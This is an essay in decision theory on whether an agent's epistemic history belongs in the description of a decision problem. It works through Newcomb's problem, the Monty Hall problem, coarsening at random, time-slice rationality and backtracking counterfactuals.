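# Does how an agent learned its information belong in the description of a decision problem?

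## What is a decision problem, and what is an epistemic history?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Much of the field's work uses decision problems, which are short descriptions of a situation in which an agent must pick one of several acts. These descriptions nearly always include what the agent knows but seldom how it came to know it, and it is not obvious that this omission is harmless.

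Ana and Ben are each offered the same two boxes and may take one or both. The contents of one box depend on an earlier prediction of what that person will do. Ana has watched a thousand earlier rounds with other people and counted ten wrong predictions. Ben has watched none, but a friend he trusts told him the rules and said that the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Some of their beliefs must differ, since Ana remembers the rounds and Ben remembers the conversation, but suppose that they agree on everything that bears on the money and are equally confident. Do Ana and Ben face the same decision problem?

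### What a description contains

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the possible states of the world, the outcome of each act in each state, the value of each outcome, and what the agent believes. Decision theorists usually write this as a table with acts as rows and states as columns. They represent the beliefs as credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the values in its row, weighted by the credences.

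The states in a decision problem have to be independent of the acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study and takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her two states. In each column of her table, not studying gives her the same exam result plus some fun, so not studying looks better. But these states aren't independent of her acts, because studying affects whether she passes. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about whether the independence should be causal or probabilistic.

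A description can also mix up facts about the world (such as how often the predictor errs), the agent's *epistemic state*, and her *epistemic history*. Her epistemic state is what she believes when she chooses, and how strongly she believes it. Her epistemic history is the sequence of observations and inferences that led her to that state. Ana and Ben face the same facts and have the same epistemic state about the boxes, but their histories differ.

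Authors often blur even the line between facts and beliefs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers call their probabilities subjective but give no formal way to tell an agent's estimate from the true frequency. He builds a model from equations, one for the causes of each variable, and represents the agent's beliefs with a separate variable, M. In his simplest example, M has two causes: the decision theory the agent follows and an error term for everything else. Ana's thousand rounds and Ben's conversation would both go into that error term. Once the model fixes which of the standard theories the agent follows, M determines what she does, so the past can affect her act only through her present beliefs, as is usually assumed.

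Chris Leong, in the forum post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, describes the corresponding habit in informal work. Writers say as little as possible about the observations an agent presumably made, and assume that she knows the setup. Leong thinks this generally works, but causes confusion when a predictor needs to know whether it can coherently put an agent in a given situation.

### Newcomb's problem

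Most of the argument about epistemic history concerns Newcomb's problem and its relatives. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In its standard form, an agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in B if and only if it predicted that she would take only B. She knows all this, but she does not know which prediction it made. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

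| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that she values money in proportion to its amount.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it would cause, holding fixed what it cannot affect. The contents of B are already in place, so the agent uses one credence, *p*, that B is full, whichever act she is considering:

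- one-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
- two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an act should be judged by how good the world is expected to be, given that the act is done. One-boxing is strong evidence that B is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty, so the credences now vary with the act:

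- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. With these sums, its expected payoff is higher whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) adds the idea that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's accurate model of her. So when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines a box that is probably empty. She therefore one-boxes, although she does not think her act causes anything in the past.

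Every number in these sums is a payoff or a present credence. Ana and Ben both use a credence of 0.99, so each theory gives Ana the same answer as Ben. If their histories matter, it must be because they bear on an assumption behind the sums.

One candidate is the evidential support for the credences. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, observes that a detailed record of 10,000 predictions would justify a precise credence that B is full *given* one-boxing, but seems to justify no particular value of *p*. He concludes that an agent with such evidence cannot compute CDT's expected utilities. She can still two-box because it pays more in either column, but that is a separate principle. So the same evidence may be enough to calculate expected utility in EDT but not in CDT.

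Nozick's own statement of the problem is more detailed than the standard form. He asks the reader to imagine a being in whose powers of prediction "you have enormous confidence", and then explains why you have it. The being has often predicted your choices correctly, and never wrongly so far as you know. It has also often been right about other people, many of them similar to you, in this very situation. Nozick adds that "one might tell a longer story", and that all this leads you to believe that the prediction will almost certainly be correct. He treats this history as a means of producing a belief, and plainly thinks that another story could have produced the same one. Later authors kept the belief but shortened the story. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) replaces the confidence with a 90% record, for use in calculations.

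Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, is unusually explicit about what the description of a problem must include. He lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem and uses different symbols for an outside observer's probabilities and the participant's. The participant's beliefs about the setup must rest on evidence that she considers strong enough to ignore the chance of being mistaken. Neal does not specify the kind of evidence, but he requires that nothing else she knows, including private facts and the progress of her own deliberation, should change her credence that the prediction is correct, given her act. His definition thus admits any history that does not change this credence, so Ana and Ben can both qualify as long as neither remembers anything that would make the predictor better or worse at predicting them in particular.

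What the agent does not know belongs to the setup as well. Cavalcanti, in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), argues that a Newcomb problem exists only if the agent has no access to the causal factors behind the prediction, because with that information she could choose so as to falsify it. (The variant in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) in which both boxes are transparent puts exactly this under strain.)

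### The view from outside and the view from inside

So far, we have represented the agent as a row of numbers that someone else supplies. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and it may know a good deal about itself.

Leong, in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, distinguishes two ways of applying a decision theory. On the *external view*, somebody outside the problem compares agents by how well they do and assumes nothing about how those agents decide. On the *embedded view*, the agent facing the problem assesses her own options, and her knowledge of herself counts as data. If she knows that her theory recommends one-boxing and that she will follow it, then "I take both boxes" contradicts something she knows.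 Only one act is consistent with the description, so the problem becomes trivial. An outside observer can use the same theory to compare one-boxers with two-boxers without contradiction.

The smoking lesion problem shows the difference. A lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking itself is pleasant and harmless, so CDT favours it. In *coherent care*, Abram Demski considers an agent who knows she follows CDT. If she expects other people to decide as she does, she must expect everyone to smoke, so she cannot believe the statistics linking smoking to cancer. If she thinks she is unusual, she can believe the statistics, but not that they apply to her. Either way, she cannot consistently hold the beliefs the problem assigns to her.

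Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent when what the agent expects matches what happens. He sees a problem with faulting a theory for poor results when the agent following it had miscalibrated beliefs. Classical decision problems contain no learning, so they require an agent who already understands her situation. Demski would drop that requirement only in exchange for guarantees about how the agent learns. An epistemic history is one thing that could show why the agent in this room is justified in her credence of 0.99.

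Sjölander's way of ranking theories is external in Leong's sense. He asks which theory would give the highest average payoff if a policy-maker could get a whole population to adopt it. If the agents' beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box, then with the usual sums CDT does better than EDT only when moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem is more relevant to Ana and Ben, because in it background factors such as education can influence both the agent's beliefs and the prediction about her. Ana's past may therefore be useful to an observer who wants to estimate what is in her box, even if it is of no use to Ana.

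The question about Ana and Ben is therefore two questions: whether the history belongs in an observer's objective description of the situation, and whether it belongs in the agent's own deliberation. The answers could be the same or different. For example, an observer might need the history to work out which agents can end up in the room, while the agent, once there, needs only her current beliefs. Or an agent might have good reason to ask how she came to hear of the offer, even though an observer who already knows the true chances would learn nothing from the answer.

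### When a counterfactual is well defined

CDT, EDT and FDT all require the agent to compare what would happen under different acts, though she will do at most one of them. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent did something, including something she does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the truth of a claim depends on how one makes the supposition. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

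A counterfactual is well defined when its description contains no contradiction and fixes one outcome, or one probability distribution over outcomes. Some descriptions fix too little. Suppose that Ana took only B and found the million. How much would she have got if she had taken both? The answer is $1,001,000 if the contents of the box are held fixed and most likely $1,000 if the predictor's reliability is held fixed, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what stays the same.

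Sjölander's equations are one way to add it. To suppose a different act, he replaces the equation that determines the act with the new act and leaves unchanged everything that does not depend on the act, including the prediction. To suppose a different decision theory, he does the same to the variable for the theory, so both the act and the prediction may change. The two procedures give definite answers to different questions.

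A counterfactual can also fail through contradiction. With a 99% accurate predictor, it is unlikely but possible that the agent takes both boxes while B is full. But if we use a *perfect predictor*, one stipulated never to be wrong, supposing that this happens contradicts the stipulation. As Leong notes in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, anything follows from a contradiction, so one could "prove" any payoff.

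The agent's knowledge of herself can cause a similar problem. EDT uses credences conditional on an act, and these are undefined in standard probability theory if she gives the act a credence of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore note that EDT's one-boxing verdict does not hold for an agent who is already certain that she will two-box.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, FDT, faces a harder case, because an FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it may not in fact have. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, which they themselves flag as the main open question. He asks why the agent could not suppose something more ordinary, such as that she is the kind of agent who chooses this act. He also notes that they give no reason for holding her certainty that she follows FDT fixed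 under every supposition. A similar question arises about her memories, since anyone who supposes that Ana took both boxes has to decide whether, under that supposition, she still watched the thousand rounds.

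## If two agents now believe the same things, can their pasts make a difference?

How an agent gets her information can change what she ought to believe. The usual demonstration is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant faces three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats, and she has no reason to favour any of them. She picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2.

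Doors 1 and 2 started out equally likely, but whether each has a chance of 1/2 now that door 3 is out depends on the host's *information protocol*, the rule that determines what he shows her in each possible case. Three possible hosts follow different protocols. The *fair host* knows where the car is, always opens another door that hides a goat, and tosses a coin when both other doors do. The *blind host* opens door 2 or door 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat, though he might have revealed the car. The *door-3 host* knows where the car is and opens door 3 whenever it hides a goat, and door 2 otherwise.

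The contestant's new credence that the car is behind door n is proportional to her old credence, 1/3, times the chance that this host would have shown her a goat behind door 3 if the car were behind door n.

| Host | Chance of a goat shown at door 3, if the car is behind door 1 | If behind door 2 | If behind door 3 | New credence in door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blind | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
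| Door-3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The fair host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. So his opening door 3 favours door 2 by two to one. With the other two hosts, what she saw was equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2.

These cases are points on a scale. *Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More* (2019) uses *q* for the chance that a host who must show a goat opens the door he did when he could have opened either. With the doors numbered as above, the contestant's credence in door 2 should be 1/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 0, the host avoids door 3 whenever he can, so opening it reveals that the car is behind door 2. If *q* is 1, he is the door-3 host, and she learns only that there is a goat behind door 3.

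The host's protocol can affect whether the contestant should switch if there is a fee for switching. When switching is free, she can switch whichever host she faces, since with a credence of 1/2 switching is as good as staying. Now suppose that switching costs a fee worth a fifth of the car. With the fair host, switching is worth 2/3 − 1/5, or about 0.47 of a car, against 0.33 for staying. With either of the other hosts, it is worth 0.30, against 0.50 for staying. She should switch with the fair host and stay with the other two, although she has seen exactly the same thing in all three cases.

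Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, makes the same point about families. Suppose you pick a two-child family at random and find out that it has at least one boy. The textbook rule divides the probability of two boys (1/4) by the probability of at least one boy (3/4), which gives 1/3. But if you found out by meeting one of the children, chosen at random, the answer is 1/2. If you were told by someone who would have mentioned a girl if there were one, the answer is 1. Hutchison proposes conditioning on "the observer has found out that there is at least one boy" instead of "there is at least one boy". When you meet a randomly chosen child, the probability of finding this out is 1/2, and the probability of finding it out *and* there being two boys is 1/4, which gives the correct answer of 1/2. He thinks 1/3 is the right answer when you learn that the family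 was drawn from those with at least one boy, rather than from all families.

### When an agent may ignore the protocol

In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) restates a demand he first made in 1985, that an agent condition on a piece of information only if a protocol had already specified it as something she might learn. To *condition* on information is to rule out the possibilities that conflict with it and rescale her credences in the rest. Shafer pictures a protocol as a tree that branches each time she learns something. Three yes-or-no observations give a tree with eight complete paths, and therefore 256 different sets of paths that she could have credences about. But she can only ever be at one of fifteen points in the tree, counting the start and the eight ends. She can therefore never condition on most of the 256 sets, so Shafer calls it an illusion that she has a method for updating on any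 information whatever.

Bayesians often reply that an agent should condition on everything she has learned, including the fact that she learned it. Shafer agrees, but thinks Bayesians concede his point by saying so. If the possibilities have to specify what she will learn and when, they already contain a protocol, and leaving it implicit is deceptive. He adds that once the demand for a protocol is explicit, it is obvious that people often can't meet it.

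One of his reasons for pessimism is that evidence can be unanticipated. Grünwald and Halpern (2003) discuss an example in *Updating Probabilities*, the Judy Benjamin problem. Judy is lost, and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular half of it. Then the radio dies. To use Shafer's method, she would need to know how probable each possible message was, given each area she might be in. She almost certainly had no such probabilities before the call, and could not have known which ones she would need.

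So it would be useful to know when the protocol makes no difference. Grünwald and Halpern distinguish a "naive" space, which contains only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated" one. Each element of the sophisticated space is a pair consisting of a world and a sequence of observations, which is an *observation sequence* in the sense of an ordered list of the inputs that the agent receives. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is always right, if she has the probabilities for it. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer exactly when the protocol satisfies a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. Suppose that the agent is told that the true world is in some set *U*. Then the condition is

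P(she is told *U* | *w*) = P(she is told *U* | *w*′) for all worlds *w* and *w*′ in *U* that have positive probability.

It works because her new credence in each world is proportional to her old credence times the chance of being told *U* in that world. If that chance is the same throughout *U*, it cancels.

When the host opens door 3 and shows a goat, he in effect tells the contestant that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The fair host fails the condition because his chance of opening door 3 is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2. The blind host satisfies it, with a chance of 1/2 in both cases, and so does the door-3 host, with a chance of 1 in both. But the door-3 host satisfies it only when he opens door 3. He opens door 2 only if the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who conditions naively will then give door 3 a credence of 1/2 when she should be certain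 of it. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a host who must show a goat cannot satisfy the condition for both of his possible announcements, however he chooses which door to open, except in degenerate cases such as a car that is never behind the contestant's own door.

The blind host satisfies the condition whichever door he opens and whatever he finds there. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always satisfies it: choose a way of dividing up the worlds without regard to which world is true, then report which part contains the true world. They compare this to picking a sensor at random and reading it. The blind host follows this procedure, since he in effect chooses between asking "Is the car behind door 2?" and "Is it behind door 3?" and lets the contestant see the answer.

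Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the things the agent might be told never overlap, so that exactly one of them is true in each world. When they do overlap, the condition can be impossible to satisfy. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a die. You will hear either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, and if it is a 3 or a 4, a random choice settles which you hear. If you hear "between 1 and 4", 1 and 2 should each get probability 1/3, and 3 and 4 should each get 1/6, because a 3 or a 4 leads to this announcement only half the time. Naive conditioning instead gives each of the four numbers 1/4. No other rule for choosing between the announcements would make naive conditioning right for both.

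Nor can an agent always check. Grünwald and Halpern report a theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins, who showed that any pattern of announcements at all is compatible with coarsening at random. A viewer who keeps a log of which doors the host opens, but never finds out where the car was, could therefore not refute the condition from her log alone. (Grünwald and Halpern warn against taking much comfort from this, because the compatibility may require giving zero probability to worlds that she considers possible.)

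### Why present credences seem to be enough

The Monty Hall problem shows that a description of the contestant's situation is incomplete if it lists only what she saw, but it doesn't show that the description must include her past. A contestant who knows which host she is facing uses that knowledge when she forms her credence in door 2, and it is hard to see how her history could make any further difference after that.

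The formulas of the standard theories support this. Let *P* be the agent's credences, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value to her of doing act *a* in state *s*. EDT assigns each act the value

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum is over all the states. CDT assigns it

U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × *u*(*a*, *k*),

where the states *k* are ones that she cannot affect. It was no accident that Ana and Ben got the same answers in Newcomb's problem. If two agents have the same credences in all the propositions that appear in the sum, including the same credences in each state given each act, and the same values for all the outcomes, then each term in one agent's sum equals the corresponding term in the other's. The totals are equal, so the acts come out in the same order, however different the agents' histories. Philosophers put this by saying that present credences *screen off* history.

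For example, a contestant facing either the blind host or the door-3 host should have a credence of 1/2 in door 2, and so should refuse to pay any fee to switch. This is true even though the two contestants believe different things about their hosts and may have learned them in different ways.

The argument requires the agents to agree about everything relevant. Each contestant might also have to give instructions now for next week's show, where she will pick door 1 again and the same host may open door 2. If he is the door-3 host and opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3. If he is the blind host and finds a goat behind door 2, the chance that the car is behind door 3 is still 1/2. So two people who agree about this week's car can have reason to give different instructions about next week's. This is consistent with the argument, because they already have different beliefs about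 how their hosts behave. A description that is adequate for one choice can therefore leave out beliefs that matter for another.

Screening off is nearly trivial mathematically, but it leaves open whether the agent ought to have the credences in the formula, and whether she needs to consider her past to find out.

### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives the most thorough defence of the view that an agent's past makes no difference to what is rational for her now. He denies that a person has to be consistent with herself over time in a way that she doesn't have to be consistent with other people. One of his examples seems to suggest otherwise. Frank, a physicist, changes his mind about the interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without getting any new evidence, and he seems irrational. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold just as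 wide a range of views, and they don't. Hedden thinks that the physicists are permitted to disagree only because they have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does from hour to hour, they too would have to agree.

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends two claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not depend directly on what attitudes you have at other times. Your past can matter only by affecting your present mental state. The second, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss defends a similar view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*.

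One of Hedden's two arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans and destroys a traveller in New York and builds two perfect copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original person. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what she should believe without settling that question, because we only need to know what evidence she has. The usual rule for updating, *conditionalization*, requires that your new credence in a hypothesis equal your old credence in it given what you have learned. That rule applies to the copy only if the traveller's credences count as the copy's old credences, so it makes what the copy should believe depend on a metaphysical question that seems irrelevant.

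His other argument starts from the idea that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, which he takes to consist of your present mental state. If so, your past beliefs are like distant facts you have never heard of, and can't affect what you ought to believe now unless they have left some trace in your mind.

The main argument on the other side is that an agent who breaks the updating rule can be led into a sure loss. In Hedden's example, your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your credence in H will be only 0.65. A bookmaker pays you a cent to accept two bets today. One pays $25 if H and E are both true, costs you $75 if E is true and H is false, and is void if E is false. The other pays $5 if E is true and costs you $5 if it isn't. If you then learn that E is true, he pays you another cent to accept a bet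 that costs $35 if H is true and pays $65 if it is false. Each bet is fair by your credences when he offers it, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. But if E is false, you lose $5 on the bets. If E is true, you also lose $5, whether H is true (25 + 5 − 35) or false (−75 + 5 + 65).

Hedden doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He compares the two selves, before and after learning E, to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does what is best by her own standards even though both end up worse off. Nobody infers from this that one of the prisoners must be irrational. He thinks that insisting the earlier and later selves are different in this respect assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

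I'm not sure this settles the matter, since most people hope to have a better relationship with their future selves than with a fellow prisoner.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts the comparison and applies it to action, treating "you" at one time and "you" at a later time as different decision-makers with different evidence. Whether an agent should instead stick to a policy she would have chosen earlier is also disputed, and the question becomes harder if she can't remember which choices she has already faced.

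Hedden's claim about attitudes is also narrower than the version of Synchronicity in Hedden's later book, quoted in Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, on which *all* requirements of rationality concern a single time. Someone could accept that present mental states determine what you ought to believe and still think there are rules for reasoning, which takes time. Two people might reach the same justified credence, one by careful calculation and the other by a lucky guess. Hedden treats whether a belief has the right basis as secondary to what one ought to believe. That seems fair for ranking acts, since both people should make the same bets.

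### A past the agent has forgotten

An agent's past can itself affect the payoffs. For example, a machine might look up how each participant learned about the game, then put $1,000,000 in box B for nine in ten of those who watched earlier rounds and one in ten of those who heard about the game from a friend. Ana watched earlier rounds, and Ben heard from a friend. Each may keep box B or exchange it, unopened, for $700,000. If they know how the machine works and remember their pasts, Ana should keep her box, which is worth $900,000 on average, and Ben should exchange his, which is worth $100,000 on average.

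Epistemic history does, in a way, change the answer here. But Ana and Ben no longer have the same relevant beliefs, because Ana believes that she watched earlier rounds and Ben believes that he didn't. A defender of present beliefs can treat how each of them learned about the game as one more fact about the world, like the contents of the box, and include it in the description as a state that the agent has credences about.

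Now suppose Ana and Ben have both forgotten how they learned about the game, and know only that half of all participants learned about it each way. Each should have a credence of 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5 that box B is full, so each should take the $700,000. An observer who has kept the records will still say that Ana's box is worth $900,000 and Ben's $100,000. The observer's description has to include their histories, but Ana and Ben can deliberate only from a description that includes their uncertainty about those histories. If Ana could look up the answer in her diary, she would keep the box if she had watched and exchange it otherwise, for an average of $800,000, so the diary would be worth up to $100,000 to her.

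This distinction helps with Hutchison's claim that probabilities are conditional on an observer's epistemic history even if the observer doesn't know that history. The claim is correct if it is about how often the observer would be right in a long run of similar cases, since those frequencies depend on how the information was actually released. But an observer who doesn't know how it was released can't use those frequencies to choose an act.

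Hedden discusses Frank Arntzenius's case of forgetting. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will go there by the mountains or by the sea. She keeps her memories if she goes by the mountains, but if she goes by the sea, the guardians replace them on arrival with false memories of the mountains. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way, she should be certain, or nearly certain, of her route. Hedden says that once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 1/2, because she would have the same memories either way. Conditionalization requires her to stay certain, because she has learned nothing new about her route.

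The case counts against including the traveller's actual history in her deliberation, but it also shows how important it is that she knows the protocol. She would remember the mountains with probability 1 on either route, so her memory satisfies the condition for coarsening at random and leaves the odds of the coin toss unchanged. If she had never heard about the guardians' practice, she would not have this reason to doubt her memory.

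One might object that the two travellers are not in the same mental state. Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is a mental state, and perhaps the traveller who went by the mountains still *knows* that she did, whereas the other only seems to remember it. Their present mental states would then differ because of their pasts. Hedden replies that the first traveller loses her knowledge on arrival, because she could so easily have held the same belief when it was false. His conclusion therefore depends partly on what knowledge requires, although he thinks other cases of lost knowledge would also support it.

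Ordinary forgetting raises the same issue. You are certain now that you had cereal for breakfast, but in ten years you will have no memory of it. Hedden thinks it would be absurd to still be certain then. Defenders of conditionalization can answer that their rule applies only when you gain evidence, but he says they then need another rule for when you lose it. He mentions that Michael Titelbaum has developed one that relates your credences at different times. Hedden prefers his own rule, on which your credences should simply fit the evidence you have now.

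His critics point to cases in which people forget their evidence but keep the belief. Suppose that Ana and a third person, Carl, both believe that a predictor is right 99 times in 100, and that neither remembers why. Ana once counted a thousand rounds, while Carl believed a rumour that he had good reason to distrust. If their present mental states are alike, a time-slice view implies that their beliefs are equally reasonable now. This seems wrong to a defender of history, who thinks that merely forgetting the source of a belief can't remove Ana's justification or give Carl one. A time-slice theorist can answer that if one's beliefs have generally been reliable, finding oneself with a confident belief is itself some evidence for it, and that this evidence is the same for Ana and Carl.

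It is also hard to say what counts as present evidence. In *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, Lisa Cassell objects that Hedden's replacement for conditionalization leads to cases in which an agent's attitudes justify conflicting bodies of evidence. A rule that can refer to the past could at least depend on which body of evidence she actually acquired.

Whether Ana and Carl's pasts make a difference to their choice of boxes depends on which credences belong in a decision problem. If they are the credences the agents actually have, both use 0.99 and get the same ranking of acts. If they are the credences the agents *ought* to have, and the critics are right, we need to know where Ana and Carl got their figure before we can write down the problem. Beliefs caused by the events they are about raise further difficulties, although Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that foreknowledge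 poses no new problem for CDT.

### Acts the agent is sure she will not do

The screening-off argument assumed that every credence in the formula exists. But EDT's conditional credences are undefined for an act with a credence of zero, as we saw, because their standard definition is a ratio:

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s* and *a*) / P(*a*).

If P(*a*) is 0, so is P(*s* and *a*), and the ratio is 0/0. EDT then leaves the act's value undefined, so it can't be compared with the value of the act she expects to do. The simple form of CDT's formula above avoids this problem because it uses P(*k*), which doesn't depend on the act.

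Two agents can then have identical tables of credences and still seem to face different problems. Ana is certain that she will take only box B, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Dana is just as certain that she will take only box B, but her box was filled by a machine that fills it for 99 people in 100, whatever they are going to do. Each of them has these credences:

| | B is full | B is empty |
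|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Take both | 0 | 0 |

Before Ana and Dana made up their minds, EDT would have given them opposite advice. Ana's calculation was the usual one, which favours taking only B. For Dana, taking only B was worth $990,000 and taking both was worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The table doesn't preserve that difference. Ana and Dana still believe different things about how their boxes were filled, but under the ratio definition EDT can't use those beliefs to calculate a value for taking both.

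This can be repaired without bringing in the past. Some philosophers treat conditional credences as basic, rather than defining them as ratios, and Hedden notes that such credences can exist even when the proposition conditioned on has probability 0. Ana can then have a credence of 0.01 that B is full given that she takes both boxes, Dana can have one of 0.99, and the screening-off argument works again. But the description must now include those conditional credences, since they can't be recovered from the table.

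Leong suggests a different repair in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. His example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows that it maximises utility. This self-knowledge makes the problem trivial, as it does for the agent who knows that she will one-box. Leong would have the agent set aside everything it knows about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise, and then compare the possible values of *p*. On this approach, at least some counterfactuals have to be evaluated from an imagined epistemic state rather than the agent's actual one.

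Constructing the imagined state requires deciding which other beliefs to drop along with a given belief. If Ana sets aside her certainty that she will take only B, she should also reconsider her credence of 0.99 that B is full, because she inferred it from what she expected to do. Dana can keep the same credence, because she got it from what she knows about the machine. A list of their beliefs would not show which beliefs rest on which. That information has to come from their conditional credences or from a record of how they reached their conclusions.

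## If the agent had chosen otherwise, would its past have been different?

Suppose again that Ana took only box B and found the million. What she would have got by taking both boxes depends on what we hold fixed, and there are two main ways to decide what that should be.

A *non-backtracking* counterfactual keeps the past as it was, including everything Ana learned, and changes only her act. The million would still have been in B, so she would have got $1,001,000. A *backtracking* counterfactual also changes whatever in the past would have led her to act differently. The predictor would probably have noticed the difference and left B empty, in which case she would have got $1,000.

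More than one past could have led Ana to take both boxes. She might have read a persuasive book on causal decision theory, in which case the predictor would be as accurate as ever and B would probably be empty. Or she might have counted five hundred mistakes instead of ten, because the predictor really was that bad. Then she would have had about an even chance of finding B full and getting $1,001,000. So anyone who backtracks has to say which part of her epistemic history would have been different, and the usual description of Newcomb's problem does not specify this.

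Both kinds of counterfactual occur in ordinary speech. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, uses an example of Frank Jackson's in which Fred stands at the edge of a roof with no net below. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another objects that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Neither seems wrong, though the two claims can't both be true on a single reading. On McNamara's account, the context determines what we hold fixed. The first onlooker holds fixed the missing net, and the second holds fixed Fred's wish to live.

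### Why causal decision theorists keep the past fixed

McNamara works with the version of CDT that Robert Stalnaker proposed and Allan Gibbard and William Harper refined in 1978. It gives an act *a* the value

U(*a*) = Σ P(*a* > *o*) × *v*(*o*),

where *a* > *o* means "if the agent did *a*, the outcome would be *o*", *v*(*o*) is the value of that outcome, and the sum is over all the outcomes. Two-boxing comes out ahead only if these counterfactuals don't backtrack.

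*Two-boxing is irrational* illustrates this with an agent who hasn't yet made up her mind. She would naturally accept both "If I were to take only B, I would get a million" and "If I were to take both, I would get just a thousand". On Gibbard and Harper's view, the one about the act she won't do is false. The paper gives a reason to doubt that English works this way: someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their formula means, so the dispute is about which kind of supposition should guide a choice.

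Fred's case suggests why causal decision theorists, who are concerned with an act's effects, prefer non-backtracking counterfactuals. Fred would jump only if there were a net, but there isn't one, so to decide whether to jump he needs to know what jumping without a net would do to him. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes the difference between backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals as one between the causes that jumping would have needed and the effects it would have.

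*Two-boxing is irrational* replies that an aim one can state only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if it gives rise to an aim one can state without a counterfactual. Suppose a businessman wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place, and believes the rival would have made $1 million. He thereby acquires the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. A committed two-boxer wants to get more than she would get by one-boxing. She thinks box B is empty, so this gives her the plain aim of getting more than nothing. But that aim can't favour two-boxing, since she has always believed that if she one-boxes she will probably get a million.

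A causal decision theorist will say that this belief is no longer relevant, because it was about what to expect on learning that she had one-boxed, and she now thinks the box in front of her is empty. I doubt that either side can persuade the other, because the principle about aims rules out in advance the kind of reason the two-boxer claims to have.

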